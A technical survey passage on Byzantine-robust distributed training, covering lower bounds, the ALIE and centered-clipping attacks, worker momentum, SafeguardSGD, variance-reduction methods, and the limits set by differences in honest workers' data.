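With p = δ/6, the number of outliers stays at or below b throughout the run with probability at least one half. The server then receives the same collection of gradients in both situations and has to return the same x. The two minima are G/μ apart, so in one of the situations x is at least G/(2μ) from the minimum. In that situation, the loss at x exceeds its minimum value by at least G²/(8μ) = δσ²/(48μ).

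In the first situation, the outliers come from workers that change from round to round and contain essential information about rare data, so a method that discards them misses the minimum. In the second, they are an attack and always come from the same b workers. A server can therefore distinguish the two situations only with information about individual workers over time, which worker momentum provides. Karimireddy and colleagues add that the lower bound would apply to every algorithm if the set of Byzantine workers could change in every round.

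The result also limits what can be proved for nonconvex losses, since the class of smooth losses includes these quadratics. On a μ-strongly convex function, the squared gradient norm is at least 2μ times the excess loss, so here it is at least a constant times δσ², regardless of μ.

The theorem requires δn ≥ 4(1 + log T), which keeps the number of outliers below b in all T rounds. A run of 10,000 rounds therefore needs at least 41 Byzantine workers, while five are enough for only a single round. The theorem does not cover the 25-worker example, although the median there drifts for a similar reason.

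### A noise lower bound that depends on κ

The floor in the convergence theorem of Ruan and colleagues grows with κ, which can be much larger than δ. Their Theorem 4.2 shows that a floor of this order can occur. For any κ and B with κB² < 1, there are a smooth problem that satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition and a (b, κ)-robust rule for which, after enough rounds,

E‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ a constant times κσ²/(1 − κB²).

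The theorem uses an aggregation rule built for the proof. In every round, the rule adds an error within the limit that κ permits, and the errors accumulate into a steady drift. The theorem proves that nobody can derive a smaller floor for memoryless training from κ alone. It does not prove that the median or the trimmed mean performs this badly, and a more specific analysis of either rule could still give a lower floor. The bound of Karimireddy and colleagues covers every permutation-invariant method, but it is smaller than this theorem's floor whenever κ is much larger than δ.

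### How strong the attacks are in practice

Later experiments confirm that ALIE can do serious damage, mostly on small image datasets and with noisy gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a standard small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and minibatches of 32. With five Byzantine workers using ALIE and no worker momentum, every robust rule they tried, including centered clipping, was significantly less accurate than plain averaging without an attack. They used 11 Byzantine workers for inner-product manipulation to amplify the attack, which suggests that five had too little effect for a useful comparison.

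In *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024), 30% of the workers used ALIE with z = 1.5 on MNIST. Accuracy under the trimmed mean and Krum dropped significantly after the early iterations. A small constant bias would have this effect, because it matters little while the gradients are large but dominates once they shrink.

The most recent tests, by Ruan and colleagues, used 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, with minibatches of one example on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10. Under ALIE, the memoryless versions of Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all did worse than the same rules with worker momentum. But the memoryless versions also did worse without any attack, and the honest workers had different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the damage from ALIE.

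ALIE is not always the most harmful attack. In the *Fixing by Mixing* experiments, the geometric median lost far less accuracy to ALIE than to the worst of the five attacks. The honest workers in these experiments had very different data, which allows other strategies, such as copying one honest worker's gradients. A rule that withstands ALIE at one value of z may therefore fail against a different z or a different attack.

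The strength of a small-bias attack also depends on the minibatch size, because the attacker's shift is a multiple of the noise. In the 25-worker example, making the minibatches 16 times as large would cut the standard deviation to a quarter and the median's average bias from 0.17σ to about 0.04σ. The honest signal of 0.1σ would then exceed the bias, and the model would move downhill until its gradient fell to about 0.04σ.

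## How worker momentum exposes a persistent bias

In a single round, honest gradients are too noisy for the server to tell a small deliberate bias from chance. Averaging over many rounds reduces the noise but not a constant bias. *Worker momentum* therefore has each worker send a running average of its own gradients instead of its latest gradient. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault introduced it as a defense in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), and Karimireddy and colleagues independently proved a convergence guarantee for it. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) calls it the leading approach, and newer methods such as *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) still aggregate worker momenta.

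### The algorithm

Every honest worker i starts with mᵢ = 0. In each round it

1. receives the current parameters x from the server,
2. computes a minibatch gradient gᵢ at x,
3. updates mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ,
4. sends mᵢ to the server.

The server applies its aggregation rule to m₁, …, mₙ and takes a step of size γ against the result. The momentum parameter β lies between 0 and 1, and β = 0 gives the memoryless method.

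In this average, a gradient from k rounds ago has weight (1 − β)βᵏ. The weights add up to 1 in a long run, so anything that is the same in every round passes through at full size. Independent noise partly cancels. Its variance is multiplied by the sum of the squared weights,

(1 − β)²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = (1 − β)/(1 + β),

so its standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √((1 − β)/(1 + β)). At β = 0.9 this factor is 0.229. A minibatch 19 times as large would reduce the noise equally, but momentum needs no additional gradient computations. The difference in cost grows with the length of the run. Dorfman and colleagues estimate that a server relying on large minibatches alone would need them to be of order T to make the bias small enough, or about T² gradients per worker over T rounds.

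Some implementations omit the factor 1 − β and use m ← βm + g. This increases the noise, but it increases a steady gradient more, and the ratio of noise to gradient is the same as with the factor. That fits El Mhamdi and colleagues' description of their method, which raises the variance but lowers the ratio of variance to gradient norm on which earlier defenses depended.

Each worker has to average its gradients over time before the server aggregates them. The order makes no difference if the server takes a plain average, because that rule is linear. But if the server takes the median in each round and then averages the medians over time, it reduces the noise without removing the bias. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, put momentum at the server anyway, because worker momentum requires each device to store a vector as large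 as the model between rounds. They acknowledge that their method is only as resilient as the aggregation rule it uses.

Momentum brings the honest workers' vectors closer together, so a Byzantine vector must be closer to them to pass as honest. Byzantine workers can still send any vector, since they don't have to average anything.

The lower bound for permutation-invariant methods also does not apply to worker momentum, because reshuffling gradients among the workers would change every mᵢ. The proof of that bound compares two situations. In the first, outliers come from all workers by chance, and in the second, they always come from the same b Byzantine workers. If every worker averages over a long period while x hardly moves, all momenta in the first situation are close to the true gradient, μx − G. In the second, the honest momenta equal the true gradient, μx, while the Byzantine ones are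 near μx − G/δ, which is μx − 5G if δ = 0.2. The median of the momenta is then close to the true gradient in both situations.

### The 25-worker example with momentum

In the earlier example, the true gradient was 0.1σ, and five Byzantine workers out of 25 shifted their values by 0.253σ, which made the median negative on average.

At β = 0.9, the honest momenta have a standard deviation of only 0.229σ. The same attack formula now gives a shift of 0.058σ, so the Byzantine workers send 0.042σ, which has the right sign. The median is about 0.06σ on average, so the server moves the parameter downhill. If the gradient shrinks along the way, as on a quadratic loss, progress stops when the gradient reaches about 0.039σ.

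| β | Approximate number of rounds averaged, 1/(1 − β) | Standard deviation of honest vectors | Attackers' shift | Median's average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | σ | 0.253σ | 0.17σ |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.229σ | 0.058σ | 0.039σ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.071σ | 0.018σ | 0.012σ |

The attack still fails if the Byzantine workers send extreme values. These values bias the median by 0.31 standard deviations of the honest workers' momentum, and the trimmed mean by 0.40. At β = 0.9, those biases are 0.07σ and 0.09σ, both smaller than the honest signal of 0.1σ.

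Krum needs more momentum. If the noise is independent across many coordinates, Krum with 25 workers accepts five identical Byzantine vectors up to about 1.25 standard deviations from the honest mean. At β = 0.9, the Byzantine workers can still introduce a bias of 0.29σ, nearly three times the signal. The bias falls below 0.1σ only at about β = 0.99.

### Momentum lags behind the gradient

The cost of averaging over time is that old gradients belong to old parameters. Their average age is β/(1 − β) rounds, which is 9 rounds at β = 0.9 and 99 at β = 0.99. If the model moves by γ‖R‖ per round, smoothness limits the resulting error to about

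Lγ‖R‖ · β/(1 − β).

With β fixed, a smaller step reduces this lag. The server can also move β closer to 1 as the step shrinks by keeping 1 − β proportional to the step size. Karimireddy and colleagues set 1 − β = 8Lγ, which keeps the lag to at most about an eighth of the length of the update, however small the step.

Their analysis of ordinary SGD with momentum shows how the two errors behave. Let eₜ be the difference between the momentum and the current gradient. If 1 − β ≥ 4Lγ, then

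E‖eₜ‖² ≤ (1 − (1 − β)/2)·E‖eₜ₋₁‖² + L²γ²β(1 + 2/(1 − β))·E‖mₜ₋₁‖² + (1 − β)²σ².

The first term is the old error, which decays. The second is the lag added by the latest step, and the third is new noise. Over a long run, the noise contributes at most 2(1 − β)σ² to the squared error, and the lag contributes at most (2Lγ/(1 − β))² times the squared length of the momentum. With 1 − β = 4Lγ, that factor is 1/4. The term −(γ/2)(1 − Lγ)‖m‖² in the descent inequality, which the memoryless proof could discard, offsets the lag here.

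*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, by Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, describes the same trade-off for many workers. A larger β brings the honest momenta closer together but moves their average farther from the true gradient. The proof therefore tracks the loss together with the average's distance from the true gradient, and sets β = √(1 − 24γL), which makes 1 − β about 12γL for small steps.

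*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) applies the running average twice. The second average doubles the mean age of the gradients and, when β is close to 1, roughly halves the noise variance left by the first. Halving 1 − β in ordinary momentum has nearly the same two effects, so the second average gains little by these measures. Momentum-based variance reduction instead corrects for the lag directly.

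### Convergence without a noise floor

Theorem VI of Karimireddy and colleagues applies when all honest workers draw from the same data distribution. It requires an aggregation rule that meets their two-parameter definition of robustness, with error constant c. With 1 − β = 8Lγ and a suitable step size, the average squared gradient norm is of order

σ√((1/n + δ)/T),

leaving out c, L, Δ₀ and terms that shrink faster. This goes to zero as T grows, whereas every permutation-invariant method keeps an error of order δσ² on some problems. Without Byzantine workers it reduces to the attack-free rate σ/√(nT).

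Since 1/n + δ equals (1 + b)/n, reaching a given bound takes about 1 + b times as many rounds as without an attack. With five Byzantine workers out of 25, it takes six times as many, which is about the same guarantee as training with four honest workers alone. The omitted constant c can make the guarantee much worse, since its proven value for centered clipping is 4000.

For centered clipping, the proof also holds only up to about 10% Byzantine workers. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove convergence for any b < n/2 with several other rules, including the trimmed mean, the median and a variant of Krum. They measure the honest spread by the largest distance between two honest vectors, and their bounds for the median and Krum grow like √n. They attribute this growth to the lack of averaging in these rules. But the κ of both rules stays bounded as n grows, so the growth more likely comes from using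 the largest distance to measure spread.

Corollary 3.5 of Ruan and colleagues allows honest workers to have different data. It sets γ = γ₀/√T with γ₀ ≤ 1/(32L), and 1 − β = 32γL. If κB² is below a suitable constant, the average squared gradient norm is of order

(Δ₀ + (1 + κ)σ²)/((1 − κB²)√T) + κG²/(1 − κB²).

With momentum, the floor no longer contains σ². Without it, an attacker could exploit noise of variance σ² in every round, whatever the step size. Momentum reduces that variance to about σ²(1 − β)/2, or 16γLσ², so a smaller step also leaves the attacker less noise to exploit.

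In the earlier example with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, the floor falls from 0.56 to κG² = (4/9)(0.25) ≈ 0.11 as β approaches 1. Setting β = 0.9 achieves most of this reduction. About 5% of the noise variance remains, so the floor is (4/9)(0.053 + 0.25) ≈ 0.13, ignoring the lag.

The first part of the bound, which comes from the initial loss, shrinks slowly because the steps are small. With the largest permitted γ₀, 1 − β equals 1/√T, so a run of 10,000 rounds uses β = 0.99 and a step of 1/(3200L). If L = Δ₀ = 1, this part of the bound is 32/√T = 0.32, almost three times the new floor. Reducing it to 0.032 takes a million rounds.

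The part of the floor that comes from G remains because differences in data persist from round to round, as a deliberate bias does. Ruan and colleagues prove that this part is the best possible for a general rule with coefficient κ. They construct a problem and a rule for which the squared gradient never falls below a constant times κG²/(1 − κB²), with or without momentum.

### Experiments with worker momentum

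El Mhamdi and colleagues ran each of 736 training configurations five times, covering two attacks and six defenses. In every case where an attack had lowered the best accuracy by at least 20%, worker momentum raised accuracy, and in more than 60% of these cases it recovered at least 20%.

Karimireddy and colleagues added momentum when training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Momentum generally made training faster and more accurate under every aggregation rule, and it helped most against ALIE and inner-product manipulation. Centered clipping with momentum performed almost as well as training without an attack. In the inner-product test, 11 of the 25 workers were Byzantine, well over the number that the theory for clipping covers.

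Farhadkhani and colleagues tested six values of β on three image datasets and found that the benefit of momentum depended on the aggregation rule. With β = 0.99 and five Byzantine workers, the rules covered by their theorem reached accuracy similar to training without an attack, under four attacks. The same rules without momentum were vulnerable, particularly to ALIE. On CIFAR-10, however, a rule that screens vectors by their norm did equally badly with and without momentum. With centered clipping, β = 0.99 reduced the damage from ALIE but made accuracy much worse when Byzantine workers used false labels, though some other values, such as β = 0.9, performed well.

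Ruan and colleagues tested more directly whether momentum removes the effect of noise. In attack-free MNIST experiments with 17 workers, they separately varied the minibatch size and how similar the workers' data were. With one example per minibatch and similar data, momentum nearly closed the large gap between the memoryless robust rules and averaging. With 64 examples per minibatch and very different data, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules stayed below the averaging baseline with or without it. Both results match the predictions from the two parts of the floor.

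In their tests with four Byzantine workers, noisy gradients and data that differed greatly between workers, momentum helped against ALIE, reversed gradients and false labels, but results still fell short of the attack-free baseline. The same pattern appeared with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, again with 17 workers.

### Attacks on the starting point of centered clipping

Centered clipping also uses history, since it starts from the previous round's output v. A worker that knows the step size can calculate v from the last change in the parameters. *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, by Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, presents an attack based on v.

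Suppose each Byzantine worker sends v + p, where the perturbation p is no longer than the clipping radius τ. The server doesn't clip these vectors, and together they move the output by δp in one step. The next round then starts from the shifted point. If all honest momenta lie within τ of v and their average stays the same, v settles at a distance of

δ‖p‖/(1 − δ)

from that average. With five Byzantine workers out of 25, the distance can be τ/4.

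This error depends on τ, so momentum doesn't reduce it unless the server also shrinks this clipping radius. Karimireddy and colleagues multiply τ by 1 − β for this form of momentum, because the radius should scale with the spread of the vectors. Their convergence theorem holds for any Byzantine vectors, including these. For centered clipping, however, it covers only small Byzantine fractions and allows large errors.

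In one CIFAR-10 comparison in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, final accuracy under the new attack ranged from 18% to 58% across twelve settings and was lower than under ALIE in nine of them. The trimmed mean of worker momenta has no starting point for an attacker to target, but its error still depends on how far apart the honest momenta are.

### Workers that become Byzantine and recover

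The theorems above assume that the same b workers are Byzantine throughout. If a worker fails only briefly, its momentum carries the error into later rounds. Suppose a machine returns 10⁹ in one coordinate of a single gradient and then works correctly. The error in its momentum takes about 175 rounds to fall below 1 at β = 0.9, and about 1,600 at β = 0.99. If such a fault hit a different machine every 100 rounds with β = 0.99, around 16 workers would carry errors above 1 at any time, which is a majority of 25.

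Dorfman and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit this to make worker momentum fail by changing which workers are Byzantine on the order of √T times in a run of T rounds. That is enough because the theory sets 1 − β in proportion to 1/√T. Each worker's momentum therefore covers about √T rounds, and one change in each such period makes about √T changes in total.

Their alternative, DynaBRO, averages within a round instead of across rounds. In each round:

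1. The server draws a number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on.
2. Each worker computes 2ᴶ gradients at the current parameters.
3. The server applies its aggregation rule three times: to the workers' first gradients, to their averages over 2ᴶ⁻¹ gradients and to their averages over 2ᴶ. Call the results R₀, R₋ and R₊.
4. It updates the model with R₀ + 2ᴶ(R₊ − R₋).

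The factor 2ᴶ offsets the probability of drawing J, so when the differences are averaged over J, all terms cancel except the first and last. The expected update is therefore about as accurate as if every worker had averaged T gradients, although each computes only about log T per round on average. The server skips the correction when J is too large or when R₊ and R₋ are too far apart. The second check limits the damage if a worker turns Byzantine partway through a round.

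Changes between rounds do not harm this method. If changes occur partway through D of the T rounds, the bound gains a term proportional to D/T, so D can be of order √T without changing the overall rate, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that all honest workers have the same data distribution and that the noise in every gradient stays below a fixed size. The second assumption is stronger than bounded variance and excludes even normally distributed noise.

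In an MNIST test, 8 of 17 workers reversed their gradients, with a new random set of eight chosen at regular intervals. The server used the trimmed mean. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed when the set changed every 100 rounds, while β = 0.9 still worked well when it changed every 20. The new method's accuracy stayed stable even when the set changed every five rounds, with the same total number of gradient computations. These experiments omitted the check on R₊ and R₋.

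The result on CIFAR-10 was less one-sided. Each of 25 workers became Byzantine at random for a fixed number of rounds, during which it attacked with inner-product manipulation. Momentum with β = 0.9 did slightly better than the new method when roughly a tenth of the workers were Byzantine at a time, but much worse in the two settings with a third or more, where Byzantine workers sometimes formed a majority. Dorfman and colleagues leave open whether a check like theirs could also protect worker momentum when the set of Byzantine workers changes.

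## Excluding suspects and reducing variance

With worker momentum, the server still aggregates every worker's vector in every round. A server that keeps a record of each worker's gradients can exclude workers that have drifted away from the rest. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) proposed SafeguardSGD, which does this for nonconvex losses, in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*. With variance reduction, workers estimate how much the gradient has changed since the previous round, which involves less noise than estimating the whole gradient again.

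### How SafeguardSGD finds suspects

The server divides the run into windows of W rounds and starts a new sum for each worker at the beginning of each window. In every round it

1. adds each remaining worker's gradient to that worker's sum,
2. picks as the "median" any sum that has the sums of more than n/2 workers within a distance θ,
3. takes a step against the average of the current gradients,
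4. removes every worker whose sum is more than 2θ from the median, starting with the next round.

The sums only determine which workers stay. The update averages the remaining workers' current gradients, so it has no lag and still gets the lower variance that comes from using many workers.

All workers compute their gradients at the same parameters, so the true gradient adds the same amount to every honest worker's sum. Honest sums therefore differ only by noise, which partly cancels and grows like √W over W rounds, while a constant bias grows like W. In the earlier 25-worker example, the Byzantine workers shifted their gradients by 0.253σ. After 100 rounds, this bias shifts their sums by 25σ, while the noise in a typical honest sum is about 10σ. After 1,000 rounds, the bias is 253σ and the noise is about 32σ.

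The proof assumes that every honest gradient is within a fixed distance V of the true gradient. A standard concentration inequality bounds the noise in a sum of t gradients by V√t times a logarithmic factor, with high probability and in any number of dimensions. The server sets θ to twice this bound, so any two honest sums are within θ of each other. The median may belong to a Byzantine worker, but more than half of the workers are within θ of it, including at least one honest worker. Every honest sum is therefore within 2θ of the median, so the server removes no honest worker.

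A Byzantine worker can avoid exclusion by keeping its sum within the limit, which allows it an average bias of order V/√W per round. Since the server averages, b such workers shift the update by about δV/√W. The window is about 1/γ rounds long, short enough that the true gradient hardly changes, so the timing of the errors within it matters little. The squared bias is then of order γδ²V² and shrinks with the step size, as does the ordinary sampling noise, which is of order γV²/n.

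With L and V set to 1 and logarithms left out, the number of rounds needed to reach ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε is of order

(δ² + 1/n)Δ₀/ε⁴.

With five Byzantine workers out of 25, δ² and 1/n are both 0.04, so training takes about twice as many rounds as without an attack. For worker momentum, the factor was six. But this bound depends on V², which can be much larger than the variance σ² in the momentum bound. If one minibatch in 100 deviates by V and the rest hardly deviate, σ² is about V²/100. The proof also assumes that the curvature of the loss changes smoothly. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that, with two windows of different lengths and some added random noise, the method finds approximate local minima, though the number of rounds then grows in proportion to d.

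### Tests of SafeguardSGD

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. The table gives test accuracy in percent. Krum cannot handle four Byzantine workers out of ten, so its column shows results with three. Zeno scores each gradient on a small sample of the server's own data. Training on the honest workers' gradients alone reached 91.7%.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Median | Geometric median | Krum | Zeno |
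|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE, z = 0.3 | 91.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 22.4 | 33.4 |
| Reversed gradient | 92.1 | 22.0 | 59.7 | 70.9 | 22.4 |
| False labels | 92.4 | 31.9 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4 | 29.4 | 74.4 | 79.3 | 77.3 |
| Reversed gradient × 0.6 | 89.3 | 21.4 | 23.1 | 28.7 | 74.5 |
| Reversed gradient × 0.7 | 92.1 | 21.6 | 20.0 | 24.5 | 33.4 |

The last two attacks target SafeguardSGD. At a scale of 0.6, the Byzantine workers stayed just within the limits and the server caught none. At 0.7 it caught some, and accuracy recovered. The server also caught no workers under the false-label and old-gradient attacks, but those attacks did no measurable harm. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, accuracy was 68% under ALIE and 60% under the 0.6 attack.

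All the other methods in the table are memoryless, so the results show how much using history helps but not whether exclusion is better than worker momentum.

### Objections to exclusion

Karimireddy and colleagues object that a fixed bound on the noise, which DynaBRO also requires, is unrealistic. They add that the usual lower bounds on training time do not apply under this assumption, so the method may be slower than necessary. Allen-Zhu and colleagues partly answer the first objection in a footnote, where they say that large deviations need only be as rare as under a normal distribution, though this adds logarithmic factors. This weaker condition still excludes heavy-tailed noise, in which rare examples produce very large gradients.

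The threshold θ is hard to choose in practice. The constants in the proof are very loose. For 25 workers, a window of 10,000 rounds and a 1% allowance for failure, they let a Byzantine worker shift its gradient by about 0.7V in every round. In the experiments, Allen-Zhu and colleagues chose tighter thresholds automatically, but this required running the task beforehand on a worker known to be honest.

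Permanent exclusion is also risky, because a single mistake loses a worker's data for the rest of the run. When Allen-Zhu and colleagues applied an earlier exclusion method for convex losses to a neural network, a simple attack made it exclude most of the honest workers, diverge or end at a very poor solution. SafeguardSGD can instead readmit all workers at the start of each long window. This lets a machine return after a temporary fault, and the theory still holds if workers turn Byzantine or recover between windows. In a test with readmission every three or six passes over the data, accuracy under ALIE remained good. But every readmission gives Byzantine workers another chance to do damage before the server detects them, and Karimireddy and colleagues consider the method sensitive to how the windows are set.

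The method also depends on honest workers having the same expected gradient. If their data differ, their sums drift apart in proportion to W, just as a biased worker's sum drifts from the rest, and the server may exclude an honest worker because its data are unusual.

### Momentum-based variance reduction

Momentum-based variance reduction reduces the lag of worker momentum by first updating the old average for the change in parameters. Let x′ be the previous parameters and x the current ones. Each honest worker draws one minibatch, computes its gradient at both points, and updates its estimate vᵢ by

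vᵢ ← β(vᵢ + gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x′)) + (1 − β)gᵢ(x).

The difference gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x′) estimates how much the gradient has changed. Both terms come from the same examples, so most of their noise cancels. For instance, if the loss on an example a is (x − a)²/2, the gradient is x − a. This varies with the example, but the difference between the gradients at x and x′ is always x − x′, so it has no noise.

Let eᵢ be the gap between vᵢ and the true gradient. Subtracting the true gradient from both sides shows that the new gap is

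βeᵢ + (1 − β) · (noise in gᵢ(x)) + β · (noise in the difference).

Ordinary momentum has the true change in the gradient in place of the last term. If the model keeps moving in one direction, those changes add up, while the noise in the differences partly cancels. For β = 0.99 and steps of length s, the squared lag of ordinary momentum can reach about 9,800L²s². With the correction, the squared error from movement is about 49L²s² if the minibatch gradients are as smooth as f.

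Workers can therefore average over a longer period without falling behind. Karimireddy and colleagues combine this estimate with a robust rule and set 1 − β in proportion to γ² instead of γ. For honest workers with the same data distribution, they prove that the average squared gradient norm is of order

(Lσ√(cδ + 1/n)/T)^(2/3),

leaving out Δ₀. Reducing this bound tenfold takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times under ordinary worker momentum. The faster rate relies on smooth minibatch gradients, which the lower bound matched by averaged SGD does not assume. Each worker also computes two gradients per minibatch.

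### Byzantine SVRG

An earlier method by Khanduri, Bulusu and colleagues (2019), in *Byzantine Resilient Non-Convex SVRG with Distributed Batch Gradient Computations*, builds on stochastic variance-reduced gradient (SVRG), which corrects a large-batch gradient with differences from small samples. Workers compute large-batch gradients at a reference point x₀. The server discards those far from a median, much as SafeguardSGD does but without running sums, and averages the rest into a vector μ. It then takes a series of steps by itself, using

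g(x) − g(x₀) + μ

as the gradient, with g computed on its own data. Byzantine workers can influence only μ, and larger batches reduce their influence.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, each machine computes on the order of (n^(−2/3) + δ^(4/3))/ε^(10/3) gradients. The dependence on ε lies between the ε⁻⁴ of SGD and the ε⁻³ of momentum-based variance reduction. Khanduri and colleagues also assume that the noise never exceeds a fixed bound. The server needs data from the same distribution as the workers' data and computes as many gradients as each worker, so the method does not suit federated learning.

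### Byz-VR-MARINA

Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, keep all gradient computation with the workers. They note that combining a robust rule with just any variance-reduction method can work badly. Previous work had paired the geometric median with a method called SAGA, and the resulting guarantee was much worse than SAGA's own even without Byzantine workers, because SAGA's analysis needs an estimate that is correct on average and robust rules are generally biased. Byz-VR-MARINA uses a recursive estimate that tolerates such a bias. It also supports compressed messages. Without compression, each round has four steps:

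1. The server sends its current estimate v and the result of a biased coin toss to all workers.
2. Every worker moves the model from x′ to x = x′ − γv.
3. With probability p, honest workers send their full gradients at x. Otherwise, they send v + gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x′), computing both gradients on the same minibatch.
4. The server applies its aggregation rule to get the next v.

Honest workers all add their differences to the same v, so their vectors vary only through these differences. If they hold the same data, the honest variance is at most of order L²‖x − x′‖²/m, where m is the minibatch size and L now also bounds how fast the gradients of single examples vary. The squared aggregation error is at most κ times this variance. As the model approaches a stationary point, its steps shorten, and an attacker has less noise to hide in. In the proof, the descent inequality contains a negative multiple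 of ‖x − x′‖², which offsets the error if γ is small enough.

In the 25-worker example, suppose the true gradient is 0.1σ and γ = 0.1/L. The model moves by 0.01σ/L per round, so the differences have a standard deviation of at most about 0.01σ. ALIE then biases the median by about 0.0017σ instead of 0.17σ. But each estimate builds on the previous one, so the bias accumulates and could reach 0.085σ after 50 rounds, nearly as large as the true gradient. A step size ten times smaller would keep the accumulated bias below 0.01σ. The next round of full gradients removes this bias completely, because honest workers with the same data then send identical vectors.

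For such workers, the average squared gradient norm is at most 2Δ₀/(γT), which falls at the same rate as in gradient descent without noise. The theorem does not require a bound σ² on the gradient noise. If the workers' data differ, the bound has an additional term, 24cδG²/p, that does not shrink as T grows, so the bound is much looser when full gradients are rare.

A full gradient requires a pass over all N examples that a worker stores, and all workers have to do this in the same round. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest p = m/N, so that full gradients add an average of m gradient computations per worker per round. The rounds in between require two gradients for each of the m sampled examples. With 25 workers, N = 3,200, m = 32 and p = 0.01, each worker computes about 95 gradients per round on average. The table uses the largest step size the theorem allows, with c = 1. It compares the method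 with exact gradient descent, which computes 3,200 gradients per worker in every round.

| Byzantine workers | Rounds per round of exact gradient descent | Gradients per worker over these rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 150 |
| 1 | 18 | 1,700 |
| 5 | 40 | 3,800 |

With five Byzantine workers, the guaranteed bound on gradient computations is higher than if full gradients were computed every time. Minibatches of 320 with p = 0.1 would reduce the bound to about 1,900 gradients.

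In their main experiment, Gorbunov and colleagues trained a logistic regression model with four honest workers and one Byzantine worker, all with access to the whole dataset. Under five conditions, including ALIE and no attack, their method's excess loss kept falling by a roughly constant factor, while SGD and worker momentum did not achieve this rate. The loss was strongly convex, so the result provides little evidence about neural networks.

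### The fewest queries that can suffice

Shi and colleagues asked how fast any method can be if all it knows about its aggregation rule is the robustness coefficient κ. They count one query each time all honest workers compute one gradient. To bring the expected gradient norm within ε of the floor caused by differences in data, the number of queries in the worst case must be at least of order

LΔ₀κσ²/ε⁴ + LΔ₀σ²/(hε⁴) + LΔ₀/ε².

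The last term is the number of steps that training needs even with exact gradients and no attack. The middle term comes from ordinary noise. Near the target accuracy, the average over the h honest workers is informative only if its variance is at most about ε². One query per worker gives a variance of σ²/h, so each of the LΔ₀/ε² steps needs σ²/(hε²) queries per worker.

The first term comes from the aggregation rule. A rule may return zero whenever the squared honest average is at most κ times the honest variance, and then the model does not move. To prevent this, each worker has to average about κσ²/ε² gradients per step. Adding workers does not reduce this number. With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, κ is at least 4/9 and 1/h is 1/13, so the two noise terms together are almost nine times the attack-free value of 1/17.

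The faster methods above are consistent with the bound, which covers methods that draw a new sample for every gradient and combine gradients with nonnegative weights. Variance reduction instead evaluates the same sample at two points and subtracts one gradient from the other. SafeguardSGD can have δ² in place of κ because it does not rely on an arbitrary rule with coefficient κ and makes a stronger assumption about the noise.

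To match the bound, Shi and colleagues replace the nonconvex problem with a series of about 32LΔ₀/ε² easier ones. Each adds L‖z − x‖² to the loss, where x is the previous solution and z the new variable. This term outweighs any downward curvature and makes the problem strongly convex. The method solves each problem with Nesterov's acceleration, a form of momentum that computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current point, and restarts several times, doubling the minibatch size each time. Early stages need little precision, so the last and largest minibatches account for most of the computation, and the two noise terms match the lower bound up to constants. Only the last term, LΔ₀/ε², has an extra logarithmic factor, which matters little when ε is small.

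This optimal method gains little over worker momentum, whose query bound has the same three terms plus κσ⁴/(hε⁴) and σ²/(hε²). Both extra terms are smaller than existing ones whenever σ²/h is below LΔ₀. Shi and colleagues did not test the optimal method because it has too many settings to tune. They tested a simpler accelerated version on MNIST with workers that held different digits. With logistic regression, its worst-case accuracy over nine attacks was higher than worker momentum's under most of 14 aggregation rules. With a convolutional network, it was best in most cases, but worker momentum was competitive.

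## When honest workers hold different data

Worker momentum and variance reduction shrink the part of the error floor caused by gradient noise, but not the part caused by differences between the honest workers' data. A better aggregation rule can't entirely remove that second part. A worker whose gradients differ from the rest in every round may be Byzantine or may hold unusual data that the model should learn from, and the server can receive exactly the same vectors in both cases.

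### Two situations the server cannot tell apart

Suppose ten workers train a model with one parameter x, and the server has to tolerate up to two Byzantine workers. There is no minibatch noise. In every round, eight workers send x, the gradient of the loss x²/2. The other two send x − a, the gradient of x²/2 − ax, where a is a positive number. These two workers could be Byzantine, or all ten could be honest, with the two holding different data from the other eight.

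1. All ten workers are honest. Their average loss is x²/2 − 0.2ax, with gradient x − 0.2a and a minimum at x = 0.2a.
2. The two workers that send x − a are Byzantine. The honest loss is x²/2, with gradient x and a minimum at x = 0.

The server receives identical vectors from the same workers in both situations, so any algorithm returns the same x in both. The minima are 0.2a apart, so x lies at least 0.1a from one of them. In the situation with that minimum, the gradient's norm is at least 0.1a, so its squared norm is at least 0.01a².

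The honest gradients in the first situation have variance G² = 0.2 · 0.8 · a² = 0.16a², so the unavoidable squared error is G²/16. Under the median or the trimmed mean, the model converges to 0, and its squared error in the first situation is G²/4, four times the unavoidable amount. Under plain averaging, it converges to 0.2a and has the same squared error in the second situation. Stopping halfway, at 0.1a, gives the best guarantee, with a squared error of G²/16 in both situations.

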